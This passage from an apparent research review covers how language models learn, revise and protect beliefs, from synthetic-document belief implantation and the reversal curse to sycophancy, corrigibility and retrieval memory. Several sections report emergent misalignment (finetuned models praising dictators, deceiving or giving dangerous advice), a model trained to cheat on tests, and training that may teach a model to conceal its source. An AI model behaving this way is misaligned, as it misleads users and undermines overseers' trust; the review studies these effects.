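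Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also found that success on simple questions can make a belief look deeper than it is. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on documents about many false facts. Each fact was stated in a marked part of the prompt, before the documents about it. They then put a new false fact in that part of the prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

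The starting figure is low partly because of how Sutradhar and Roger counted. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of its answers, but usually said where the fact came from. The 86% figure is for new facts from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower for facts from two public datasets. The belief was also weaker under pushback than in models trained on a single false fact. When Sutradhar and Roger added training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, the score rose further. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning its source without changing how much it believed the fact.

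### One direction and one language

A model that can state a fact may be unable to use it when a question comes in a different form. After training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*", a model may fail to say who directed that film. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts stated in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on other facts stated in only one direction. Models trained in the standard way, to predict each word from the words before it, could reverse almost none of the one-way facts.

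*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to word order. The models in that study understood inverse relations, and they answered about equally well in both directions after seeing facts in both orders. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which models handled reversals and syllogisms much better when the facts were in the prompt than when they were learned through finetuning.

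Training that hides some words and makes the model fill them in can help it reverse facts learned in one direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models, trained this way, reversed 45% or 86% of such facts about fictional celebrities, depending on the type of model. Success fell to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple classifier could find no distinctive relation between them. The models seem to have stored two separate entries instead of one fact usable in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-weight model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing only its training data.

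Facts also spread poorly between languages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on two languages and controlled how often each fact appeared in each. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in language A = constant + *a* × (exposures in A) + *b* × (exposures in B)

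The ratio *b* ÷ *a* measures how much reading a fact in language B helps the model answer in language A, compared with reading it in A. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million weights. At that rate, about 110 exposures in one language help the model answer in the other as much as one exposure in that other language. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion weights, where about 17 exposures would have the same effect as one.

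Differences in grammar or culture might explain this, so Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. The copies had the same words and grammar, but each word had a different code number and embedding in each copy. The models shared no measurable knowledge between the copies, so separate codes were enough to create compartments in a single set of weights. When the researchers forced the two versions of each word to share 20% of their embedding, the ratio rose to 8.6%, and at 50% it reached 82.7%.

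Real languages usually share some codes, such as those for names and numbers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) used a different measure and scored transfer from English to Persian at 39.9%, although most facts learned in English were still not accessible in Persian.

### Questions that need two steps

Some questions require a model to use one fact to look up another. To name the head of state of a woman's country, a model must first work out her country and then recall who leads it. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, finetuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on new facts of this kind. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions that depended on them. Before the edits, the same models had correctly answered 51–54% of the corresponding questions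 about facts they already knew. Both times, they had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

Shi found that the models could still carry out the second step, but that finetuning had put the new fact in the wrong form for that step. The second step starts to use the country in the middle layers, but finetuning mostly changes the model's final output. In one model, at the layer where the second step finishes using the country, the internal state was still closer to the old country than the new one in 62% of questions.

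To confirm this, Shi replaced that internal state with the one the model has when it reads a neutral sentence about the new country. This raised the same model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one did not help. Shi then designed a training method that moves the internal state towards the new country and keeps the corresponding states for other people unchanged. The results for one of the three models were as follows.

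| | Ordinary finetuning | Finetuning with practice questions | Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions answered correctly | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Correct answers kept about others with the same type of fact | 42% | 39% | 66% |
| Correct answers kept about unrelated facts | 83% | 82% | 92% |

After ordinary finetuning, the change failed to spread to most answers that depended on the new fact. It also spread too far, and the model lost more than half of its correct answers about the same type of fact for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. Direct editing can fail in both ways too. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that edits to later layers took effect too late to be used in the second step of a multi-hop question, and that edited models gave the new answer even where the context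 called for a different one.

Models also fail some two-step questions when no fact has been edited. *Omanic* (2026) found that models answering directly got only about 60% of multi-step questions right, even when they could answer each step on its own.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Finetuning can also change answers that have no obvious connection to the training material. In the best-known example, described by Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave such misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material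 for a security course. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce the effect.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested for it across eight models and 13 datasets, excluding questions on the same subject as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers hardly changed, so finetuning on those prompts was not enough to cause the effect. Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers could misbehave in different ways, such as deceiving people or giving dangerous advice.

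Finetuning on material that is neither harmful nor false can also shift a model's answers on other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers that were factually defensible but leaned right. The model's answers also moved right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while finetuning on left-leaning economics answers moved them left. On a set of open questions about social groups, 28% of the right-trained model's answers were extreme, compared with none before finetuning. Finetuning also shifted answers on everyday subjects such as planning a holiday or choosing food, but hardly changed answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

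These changes can affect what a model represents as true, as well as what it says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned models to speak as historical people and used probes to check whether the models represented those people's mistaken beliefs as true. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, role-play training raised the score of these beliefs by only 0.05 in the larger of two models. In a version of the same model with emergent misalignment, the score of false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. That version also used false claims in later reasoning 82% of the time, compared with about 35% after role-play training.

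One explanation is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about what kind of person is speaking. A person who gives dangerous medical advice is likely to give bad financial advice too. If the model represents that character the same way across subjects, training on one subject will affect the others. Nadaf looked for such a representation in a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful training. Blocking it during finetuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the model's internal activity of equal size had no effect. Adding it to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time.

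Blocking the representation also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so Nadaf's intervention did more than limit the spread. The answers of Nadaf's own finetuned models also did not show the difference between insecure and educational code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the breadth of the spread by how similarly a model represents different examples, without describing models as if they had personalities. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the cause is still disputed, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

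A belief that passes the depth tests may not control this kind of spread either. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that a form of cheating on tests was acceptable. The model expressed this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. When later training taught it to cheat, it still became broadly misaligned, as if it had kept its original association between cheating and bad conduct. Documents that linked two previously unconnected ideas did steer later learning as intended. At the scale they tested, adding a new association was easier than overriding an old one.

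### What decides how far a change spreads

An update spreads to answers that use the same internal representations, whether or not those answers logically depend on the changed fact. In the simple network with questions A and B, training on B changed the answer to A in proportion to the overlap between their inputs. Something similar seems to happen in language models, although their many layers make the overlap much harder to calculate.

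Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which existing knowledge helps new facts to spread. They taught models arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule, such as "crab" for every place in Europe and "zebra" for every place in Asia. The training data included the labels for Paris and other places, but not the rule. The researchers then asked the models for the label of a place not in the training data, such as Munich.

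Some kinds of knowledge supported this inference much better than others, even when the models could recall them equally well. The best predictor was whether a simple probe could read the relevant property, such as the continent, from the model's internal activity before finetuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation with success was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models, and remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall of the original facts, how common the names were, and the number of examples and possible answers. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support new learning "active" and those a model can only recall "inert".

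The extent to which representations are shared can explain both why some changes fail to spread and why others spread too far. The two copies of English had separate embeddings, so facts did not spread between them. In Shi's experiment, different people's citizenship probably relied on some of the same weights, so changing one person's citizenship damaged answers about others. Insecure code may have had such broad effects because the model used one representation of the speaker's character for many subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use the model's internal activity before the narrow finetuning to predict which questions would receive misaligned answers afterwards. They also found that finetuning shifted the activity for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions.

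The training material also determines which representations change. Training on a single sentence may change only the answer to one question, while training on varied documents can connect a fact with many of its uses. Repeating a narrow set of examples can also reinforce something they share that the developer never meant to teach, such as a political outlook. Graham and colleagues found that putting a few of the training examples in the prompt usually shifted a model's other answers in the same direction as finetuning did, but by much less. A developer who relied on this check would therefore underestimate the effect of finetuning.

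## Whether language models protect their central beliefs

A language model's answers can also change during a conversation, while its weights stay the same. If a model has core beliefs, it should give them up less readily than peripheral ones when a user argues against them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, challenged models on five well-established propositions: that the Earth is round, that astronauts landed on the Moon, that living things evolved, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They considered the proposition about Madrid the most peripheral because it supports fewer other beliefs, though it is no less certain than the rest.

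### Twenty turns of pressure

Each conversation opened with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The user then had 20 moves of four kinds. Some appealed to friendship or trust. Some argued that the model had only learned patterns from data it could not check, so did not really know anything. Some used the model's earlier concessions against it, and others criticised how it argued instead of answering its arguments. None offered evidence against the fact itself. Sokol and colleagues ran five fresh conversations for each model and proposition. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly withheld judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty and still affirmed the fact.

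All eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship or trust were enough. Their eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted longer, but each gave way at least once. Some pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create and rejected the user's premise, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. Usually the model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, then applied that reasoning to the fact under discussion, and finally withdrew its claim.

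That last step is poor reasoning. A user is about as likely to say that a model can't check its training data if the Earth is round as if it isn't, so under Bayes' rule the remark has a likelihood ratio of about 1. At most, the remark is a reason to be slightly less sure of everything, not to doubt the shape of the Earth in particular.

How often models reason this badly is unclear, because a model counted as failing if it gave way in just one of its 25 conversations. A model that gave way at random in one conversation out of ten would have a 93% chance of doing so at least once. Sokol and colleagues did not report how often models gave way, or how many endorsed the falsehood and how many merely suspended judgement. Suspending judgement about whether 2 + 2 = 4 is a smaller mistake than asserting that the answer is 5. They also write in one place that every conversation ran for all 20 turns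 and in another that it stopped as soon as the model gave way, so models may not have had a chance to recover.

The experiment also did not compare these five facts with others that are equally certain but have little depending on them, so it cannot show whether models protect the five more than trivia. It shows only that models do not protect them absolutely, which is consistent with Quine's view that even central beliefs can be revised. Kim and Thorne made such a comparison in an earlier study, which Sokol and colleagues cite. In that study, models sometimes protected the central claims but often treated all claims as equally easy to revise.

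Sokol and colleagues also did not test any people. They predict that people would, more often than the models, admit that they can't answer the sceptical argument but keep the belief anyway. They note that no model did this when it gave way, but a model that had done so would not have been counted as giving way. The prediction is plausible for 2 + 2 = 4, but for beliefs in general, there is only weak evidence that people resist changing a belief because it is central.

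More recent models hold up well against simpler pressure. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) presented models with a student's correct solution to a problem about the forces in a structure, along with the student's insistence that it was wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed the correct work 92.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 98.5%, more often than either solved the problems unaided (86% and 95%). However, this test applied much less pressure than 20 hostile turns, and it did not challenge a core belief.

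### How far real evidence moves a model

A model that never revised its beliefs would have passed Sokol and colleagues' test perfectly. To test whether models revise their beliefs well, researchers have to give them evidence that should change those beliefs.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with published biology. A model read a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. It then saw up to 16 results from other experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. The researchers knew the result of the experiment that had tested the hypothesis directly, but kept it from the model. They measured each revision on a logarithmic scale of odds, in units called decibans:

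movement = 10 × log₁₀(new odds ÷ old odds)

An increase of ten decibans means the odds are ten times higher, and an increase of three means they roughly double. The scale measures how strongly a model responds to evidence, regardless of its starting confidence.

After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved least of the models towards the right answer, by 1.39 decibans on average. Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion weights, had moved most, by 4.37 when it answered without reasoning first. Those shifts would raise a probability of 50% to 58% and 73%, respectively.

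Qwen3 moved most, but its forecasts had the largest average squared error of any model's, at 0.33. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Claude Opus 5 also did worse than that, at 0.28. Both models could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but the probabilities they stated were badly off.

Igoe and colleagues also checked whether individual revisions were the right size. When a model multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by ten, such hypotheses should turn out true at ten times the previous odds. Qwen3's revisions were about eight times too large in decibans, a logarithmic measure of odds, so when it multiplied the odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Every model overreacted to some extent, even Claude Opus 5. A model can overreact and still change its estimate little overall if it revises upward after one result and downward after the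 next. The measure probably exaggerates the overreaction, because the probabilities that models write out vary somewhat at random from one answer to the next.

Igoe and colleagues reduced Qwen3's error to 0.19 by training it further with a reward for accurate probabilities. The outcomes justified 89% of the size of its revisions, up from 13% before this training. The items were all short summaries of experiments in a fixed format, half of them about true hypotheses, and the benefit only partly carried over to a field of biology left out of the training.

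In medicine, the direction of the evidence can matter as well as its strength. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours. The researchers kept its previous estimate fixed and made the patient's breathing measurements worse or better by matching amounts.

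| Change in the measurements | Slight | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse: rise in estimated risk (percentage points) | 16 | 31 | 45 |
| Better: fall in estimated risk (percentage points) | 12 | 19 | 26 |

The model almost always revised its estimates in the right direction, and stronger evidence led to larger revisions. But it responded more to bad news than to good, partly because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang divided each revision by the room available, the asymmetry reversed a little for slight changes but remained for moderate and strong ones. A model like this would be slow to revise its estimate when a patient was recovering.

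The model's previous estimate also influenced it too much. With the patient's data unchanged, telling the model that its last estimate had been 90% instead of 10% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. Some influence could be reasonable, because an earlier estimate may reflect information that is no longer available. But showing the model its previous estimate made the next one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested this way. Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong reduced its influence only slightly and made the errors worse.

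The experiments with altered measurements used one model, which had 8 billion weights and was bad at the task to begin with. Given a patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it rated the first as the higher risk only about 55% of the time. It is unknown whether a model that predicts well would revise its estimates in the same lopsided way.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

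Two beliefs can agree exactly and still respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias wants to predict the next toss. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After one head in two coin tosses, the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, and it is the same after 20 heads in 40. Another head raises the first prediction to 60% but the second to only 51%, because the second rests on more evidence. That difference in evidence can't be seen from the predictions until there is another toss.

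Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coins to measure how much evidence language models treat a belief as resting on. They gave a model some tosses, added 16 new ones and compared how much each set influenced its answer:

worth of the old belief = number of new tosses × (influence of old tosses ÷ influence of new tosses)

If 64 old tosses have four times the influence of 16 new ones, the old belief counts as 16 × 4 = 64 tosses, which is the correct value. In nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 when the model had read them as a list of outcomes, and as between 9 and 151 when it had read only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Changing the question could change the figure severalfold, even when the right answer was the same.

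The errors almost disappeared when three of these models reasoned in writing first. They wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum, and they then gave 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67. If a model miscounted, it answered from the wrong total. Two commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave the 64 tosses a weight near 64, whether they read them as a list or as totals. Li and colleagues think that the open models store an answer without any record of the evidence for it, and determine how confident to be in it by rereading the text they were given.

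These beliefs were about imaginary coins and were formed from a prompt, so facts that a model learned in training might behave differently. The result still matters for testing core beliefs, because testers can't tell from a model's answer, or even its stated confidence, how much contrary evidence would change the answer. It also matters for assistants that summarise long conversations to save space, because a summary may preserve a conclusion exactly and yet leave the model far too ready, or far too reluctant, to revise it.

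### Yielding to pressure and ignoring evidence

A model can fail by dropping a right answer because someone objects, or by keeping a wrong one when someone offers good evidence against it. Researchers call the first fault sycophancy, on the assumption that the model gives in to please the user. A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer can't distinguish the two faults, because a model that keeps even its wrong answers would get an excellent score for resisting pressure.

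*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often models abandon right answers under pressure and how often they correct wrong ones when given evidence. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a passage containing evidence for the right one. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gave up 71% of its right answers and corrected 61% of its wrong ones. Qwen3, a model of the same size, gave up only 17% and corrected 54%. So a model can be much firmer under pressure and still correct nearly as large a share of its wrong answers when given evidence.

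Training a model to keep its right answers often made it worse at using good evidence, and vice versa. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep its right answers, it yielded 33 percentage points less often on fact-checking questions, but its use of good evidence fell by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once improved both on three of the four sets of questions for Llama 3.1, but on only one of the four for Qwen3.

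Larger models show a similar link. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a suggested answer that differed from their own and was right half the time. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 deferred to users far less often than Sonnet 5 did, but it also rejected most suggestions from sources described as reliable.

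Shapira and colleagues argue that yielding to users is mostly ordinary updating that gives unsupported claims too much credence. Models followed a user's false claim about as often when only an independent grader would see the answer, which would be odd if they were seeking the user's approval. In each of two smaller models, the researchers then set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to yielding. The models yielded less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also learned less from reliable sources, even when those sources were right. When the researchers searched separately for the weights behind learning from reliable sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000. This overlap would explain why training against one behaviour affects the other.

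However, a model can resist false assertions without also rejecting valid corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about equally well, but Grok 4.6 accepted far more valid corrections.

The test itself can also hide a model's ability to correct itself. In Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, a user doubted each answer without giving any reason. With room for only 96 word-pieces of reply, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With room for 1,024, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. The objection contained no evidence about the question, but it prompted the model to work through the problem again. Whether that helps overall depends on how accurate the model was at the start:

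change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those abandoned)

The model began with 66% of its answers right. When it reconsidered, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and changed 14% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of about six percentage points. At the same two rates, it would have lost about eight points if it had begun with 90% right. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, so firmness may be justified in a strong model even where it would be a fault in a weak one.

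### Which beliefs should be hard to change

Developers also have to decide which of a model's commitments should be hard to change, and for whom. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if people can change its behaviour even when it has an incentive to resist. Hase and colleagues apply the idea to beliefs. A completely corrigible model would accept any edit, however much it conflicted with the model's other beliefs.

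Hase and colleagues think there are good reasons to want models whose core beliefs can be edited. If everyone trusted a claim, developers would want the model to adopt it even if it overturned a core belief. An editing method that works for a singer's latest album might also fail on something more central, so engineers should test it on the hardest cases. But nobody knows what the right result would be in those cases. If an engineer edited a model to hold that the Moon is made of cheese, the model would need new accounts of how the solar system formed and what the Apollo astronauts brought back. Nobody has the correct answers to such questions, so developers can't score the edit. A model that accepts any edit will therefore accept some whose consequences its developers can't foresee. Hase and colleagues allow that a few edits, such as 2 + 2 = 5, may be so destructive that no method should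 have to handle them.

One argument for protecting some of a model's beliefs is that people might try to change them. Users tell every public chatbot false things, and sometimes it should doubt them. Other people finetune models to remove their safety training or to recover dangerous knowledge that the developer had suppressed. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model should resist such changes. Developers can't make the weights impossible to alter, but they could make tampering harder, for instance with a mechanism that ruins the model when someone attempts it. A model could also express doubts about a claim that someone had trained it to make. When Hase and colleagues wrote, tests of model editing did not specify whether the model should accept or reject an edit.

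Protecting a model's central beliefs also preserves its mistakes. Developers can train a falsehood or a badly chosen rule into a model without noticing, and a mechanism that stops attackers from changing the model's beliefs could also stop developers from correcting the error. Protected beliefs can also become outdated. Kazakhstan moved its capital in 1997, and a model that treated capitals as fixed would have kept giving the old one.

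These positions conflict less if a belief can be hard to change in one way and easy to change in another. A chatbot should accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain if the Spanish government announces the move, but not because a user appeals to their friendship. Its developers should also be able to train it to say so. The chatbot can meet these requirements without special protection for its belief about Madrid, as long as it gives official announcements a lot of weight as evidence and friendship none. The same applies to the Moon landings and evolution, except that overturning those beliefs would take far more evidence. Arithmetic is the best candidate for special protection, because it is hard to imagine any observation that should make a model doubt that 2 + 2 = 4.

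Values are harder to deal with than factual beliefs, because no measurement can show that a value is wrong. Suppose a developer gives a model a rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon. If a clever enough argument could suspend the rule, the rule would fail against the people it is meant to stop, since they have the most reason to look for such an argument. It therefore makes sense for the rule to hold whatever a user says. But the developer may have written the rule so broadly that it blocks vaccine research, and somebody must then be able to change it. The strongest case is for values that users can't change in conversation but that whoever is responsible for the model can revise.

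That arrangement depends on being able to tell the responsible people from everyone else. A company that keeps its model's weights private can control who trains it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can finetune the model just as the developer could. Any protection that hinders strangers from changing the model therefore also hinders the developer's customers with a good reason to change it.

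It is also hard to tell whether a commitment is firm. Developers can train a model to withstand the arguments that defeated its predecessor, and it will then pass tests that use them. But a model that holds firm only against familiar arguments has learned to recognise them, and its commitment may be no stronger than before. Sokol and colleagues propose trying new kinds of pressure, in a new order, on propositions the developers had not prepared the model for.

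## Keeping changeable knowledge outside the weights

Some facts, such as who holds an office, change too often for developers to retrain a model each time. Developers can instead keep these facts in a separate store and have the model look them up, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model still relies on its weights for language, reasoning and general knowledge.

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant of this kind. The store holds thousands of short notes, including "Hale became finance director in January 2024". A program called a retriever has computed an embedding, a list of numbers, for each note, and notes with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When someone asks who the finance director is, the retriever computes an embedding for the question, finds the notes with the closest embeddings and puts their text in the prompt. The model uses these notes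 to answer "Hale".

In September 2025, Lind takes over. Somebody adds a note with the new name and date, the retriever computes its embedding, and the assistant can now name Lind without any change to its weights. Anyone can inspect or remove the new note. Adding a dated note is safer than overwriting the old one, because someone may later ask who approved a payment in 2024.

### How the old answer survives

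The retriever may miss the new note, or rank it below the old one. Both notes match the question about equally well, and embeddings often represent dates poorly, as Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, point out. Their system, Chronos, therefore scores each note on its date as well as its meaning:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−gap ÷ τ)

The gap is the time between the note's date and the period the question is about. The constant α sets the balance between meaning and date, and τ sets how quickly a note's score falls as the gap grows. Suppose α is 0.5, τ is 12 months and the question is about October 2025. If Hale's note has a similarity of 0.90 and Lind's has 0.85, Hale's scores 0.54 and Lind's scores 0.89, so Lind's ranks first.

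The date score can also be higher for the wrong note. In August 2025 Hale was still in office, but Lind's note is only one month from that date and again scores 0.89, while Hale's scores 0.55. Chronos therefore gives the model several notes in date order, along with a timeline for each person or organisation, so that the model can identify who held the post at the time.

Even with the right note in the prompt, a model may answer from what it learned in training, much as Claude Opus 5 rejected most suggestions from sources described as reliable. Retrieved notes also sometimes displace correct knowledge in the weights. Liu and colleagues tested this with facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025, using models whose training data ended before 2024. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, answered correctly.

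| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One newer fact | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct editing of weights (ROME) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Finetuning | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 |
| Plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 |

A question about one newer fact might ask who was the world's richest person on a given day. A question about several dates might ask for everyone who held that position during 2024. One question about several subjects asked which company's rising share price had caused Elon Musk to lose the position.

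After finetuning, the model knew many single facts but could rarely combine them. Plain retrieval did better on every kind of question about newer events, but made the model much worse on questions about older ones, probably because the store contained only events since 2024 and the retriever filled the prompt with notes from the wrong period. Chronos avoids this by asking the model to recall relevant older events and adding them to the timeline. When Liu and colleagues removed that step from a version using GPT-4o, accuracy on older questions fell from 64% to 6%. All the models they tested were old by 2026, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant notes.

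A correct update can also leave outdated conclusions elsewhere in the store. Suppose Hale's sister runs the company's internal audit team. The assistant once concluded from this that an outside firm should audit the accounts, and saved the note "An outside firm audits the accounts". Lind has no relatives at the company, so the reason no longer applies, but the note remains. A search for notes about Hale would miss it because it doesn't mention Hale.

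### Recording the reasons for a belief

The computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a solution to this problem in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). In his design, one program draws conclusions and another records the justification for each. Every belief is either "in" (currently accepted) or "out". A justification lists the beliefs that must be in for the conclusion to hold, and sometimes beliefs that must be out. For example, the system might assume that the finance director can sign a contract as long as "the director is on leave" is out.

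The system would justify the conclusion about the outside auditor with two beliefs: that Hale is finance director and that Hale's sister runs internal audit. When Lind replaces Hale, the first belief goes out. The system uses its records to find everything that rested on that belief, and the conclusion about the auditor goes out too, unless it has another justification, such as a bank's requirement for an outside audit. Two beliefs that support only each other do not stay in. The system keeps its records of beliefs that are out, so it could restore the conclusion without repeating the reasoning if Hale returned.

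The system also uses the records when it finds a contradiction. It traces the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, gives one up and notes that they failed together, so that it doesn't try that combination again. AGM, the logicians' theory, includes no record of reasons. People often seem to lose track of their reasons, which may contribute to belief perseverance.

None of the memory systems in the 2026 benchmarks described here keeps records like Doyle's. Chronos links events that are close in time or involve the same person or organisation, so it would connect Hale's appointment to Lind's but not to the choice of auditor. Spreadsheets do track dependencies. When someone changes a cell, the program recalculates every cell whose formula uses it. This works because a formula names all its inputs. A language model's conclusion also depends on knowledge in its weights, and the model may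 not report accurately which notes it used. A developer could still have the assistant list the notes behind each conclusion it saves and flag the conclusion for review when any of those notes changes, which would have flagged the note about the auditor.

### Models that learn to look facts up

In ordinary retrieval, the model's weights still contain the old fact. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look up specific facts instead of memorising them. Researchers now call these limited memory language models.

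Zhao and colleagues used one model to mark the facts in Wikipedia articles. Before Napoleon's date of birth, for example, it inserted a query for "Napoleon" and "birth date", followed by the answer. The queries and answers also went into a database of 54.6 million facts. The researchers then trained new models on the marked articles to predict each next word as usual, but did not count errors on the inserted answers. This taught the models when to look up a fact and how to continue once they had it, but did little to make them memorise it. When a trained model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the answer.

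A model of this kind with 382 million weights wrote short biographies in which 32% of the claims were correct. An ordinary model of the same size and training scored 14%, and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 34%. Without its database, the first model scored 13%.

Facts stored in the database were easy to delete. Zhao and colleagues taught a model about invented authors and then removed some of them from the database. On questions about the removed authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned about them, and its other answers were unaffected. A leading method that removes facts by retraining the weights made the model worse at other things.

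The original version could store only facts that fit a fixed form, such as a person and a date of birth. In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the store can hold any short phrase, and the model searches it using its own internal activity. A version with 360 million weights answered 21.7% of deliberately difficult factual questions, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Without the store, the Co-LMLM model answered 0.5%. On another test, most of its errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and fewer came from failing to look anything up. It rarely misused a fact it had retrieved.

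The separation is incomplete, since the model could still finish 33% of simple factual statements without the store, compared with 54.5% with it. Both studies also tested deleting facts rather than replacing them. Replacement may be harder in Feldman and colleagues' design, because the store has a separate entry for every marked phrase in the source text, which means about 240 million entries for Wikipedia alone. An official's name could appear in dozens of entries, and an editor would have to find the ones about the present and leave the rest. Further training could also change the model's internal activity so that its searches no longer matched the store, a problem Feldman and colleagues leave to future work. Other engineers add trainable memory layers to the network, but people can't directly read or edit what those layers hold.

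### Keeping notes or keeping the transcript

An assistant that works on a long series of tasks can also write its own notes. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether this kind of experience helps in six domains: fixing software, monitoring radio channels, predicting patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each domain has regularities that a system can discover only by working on the tasks. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system both with and without its earlier experience:

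gain = reward with experience − reward without it

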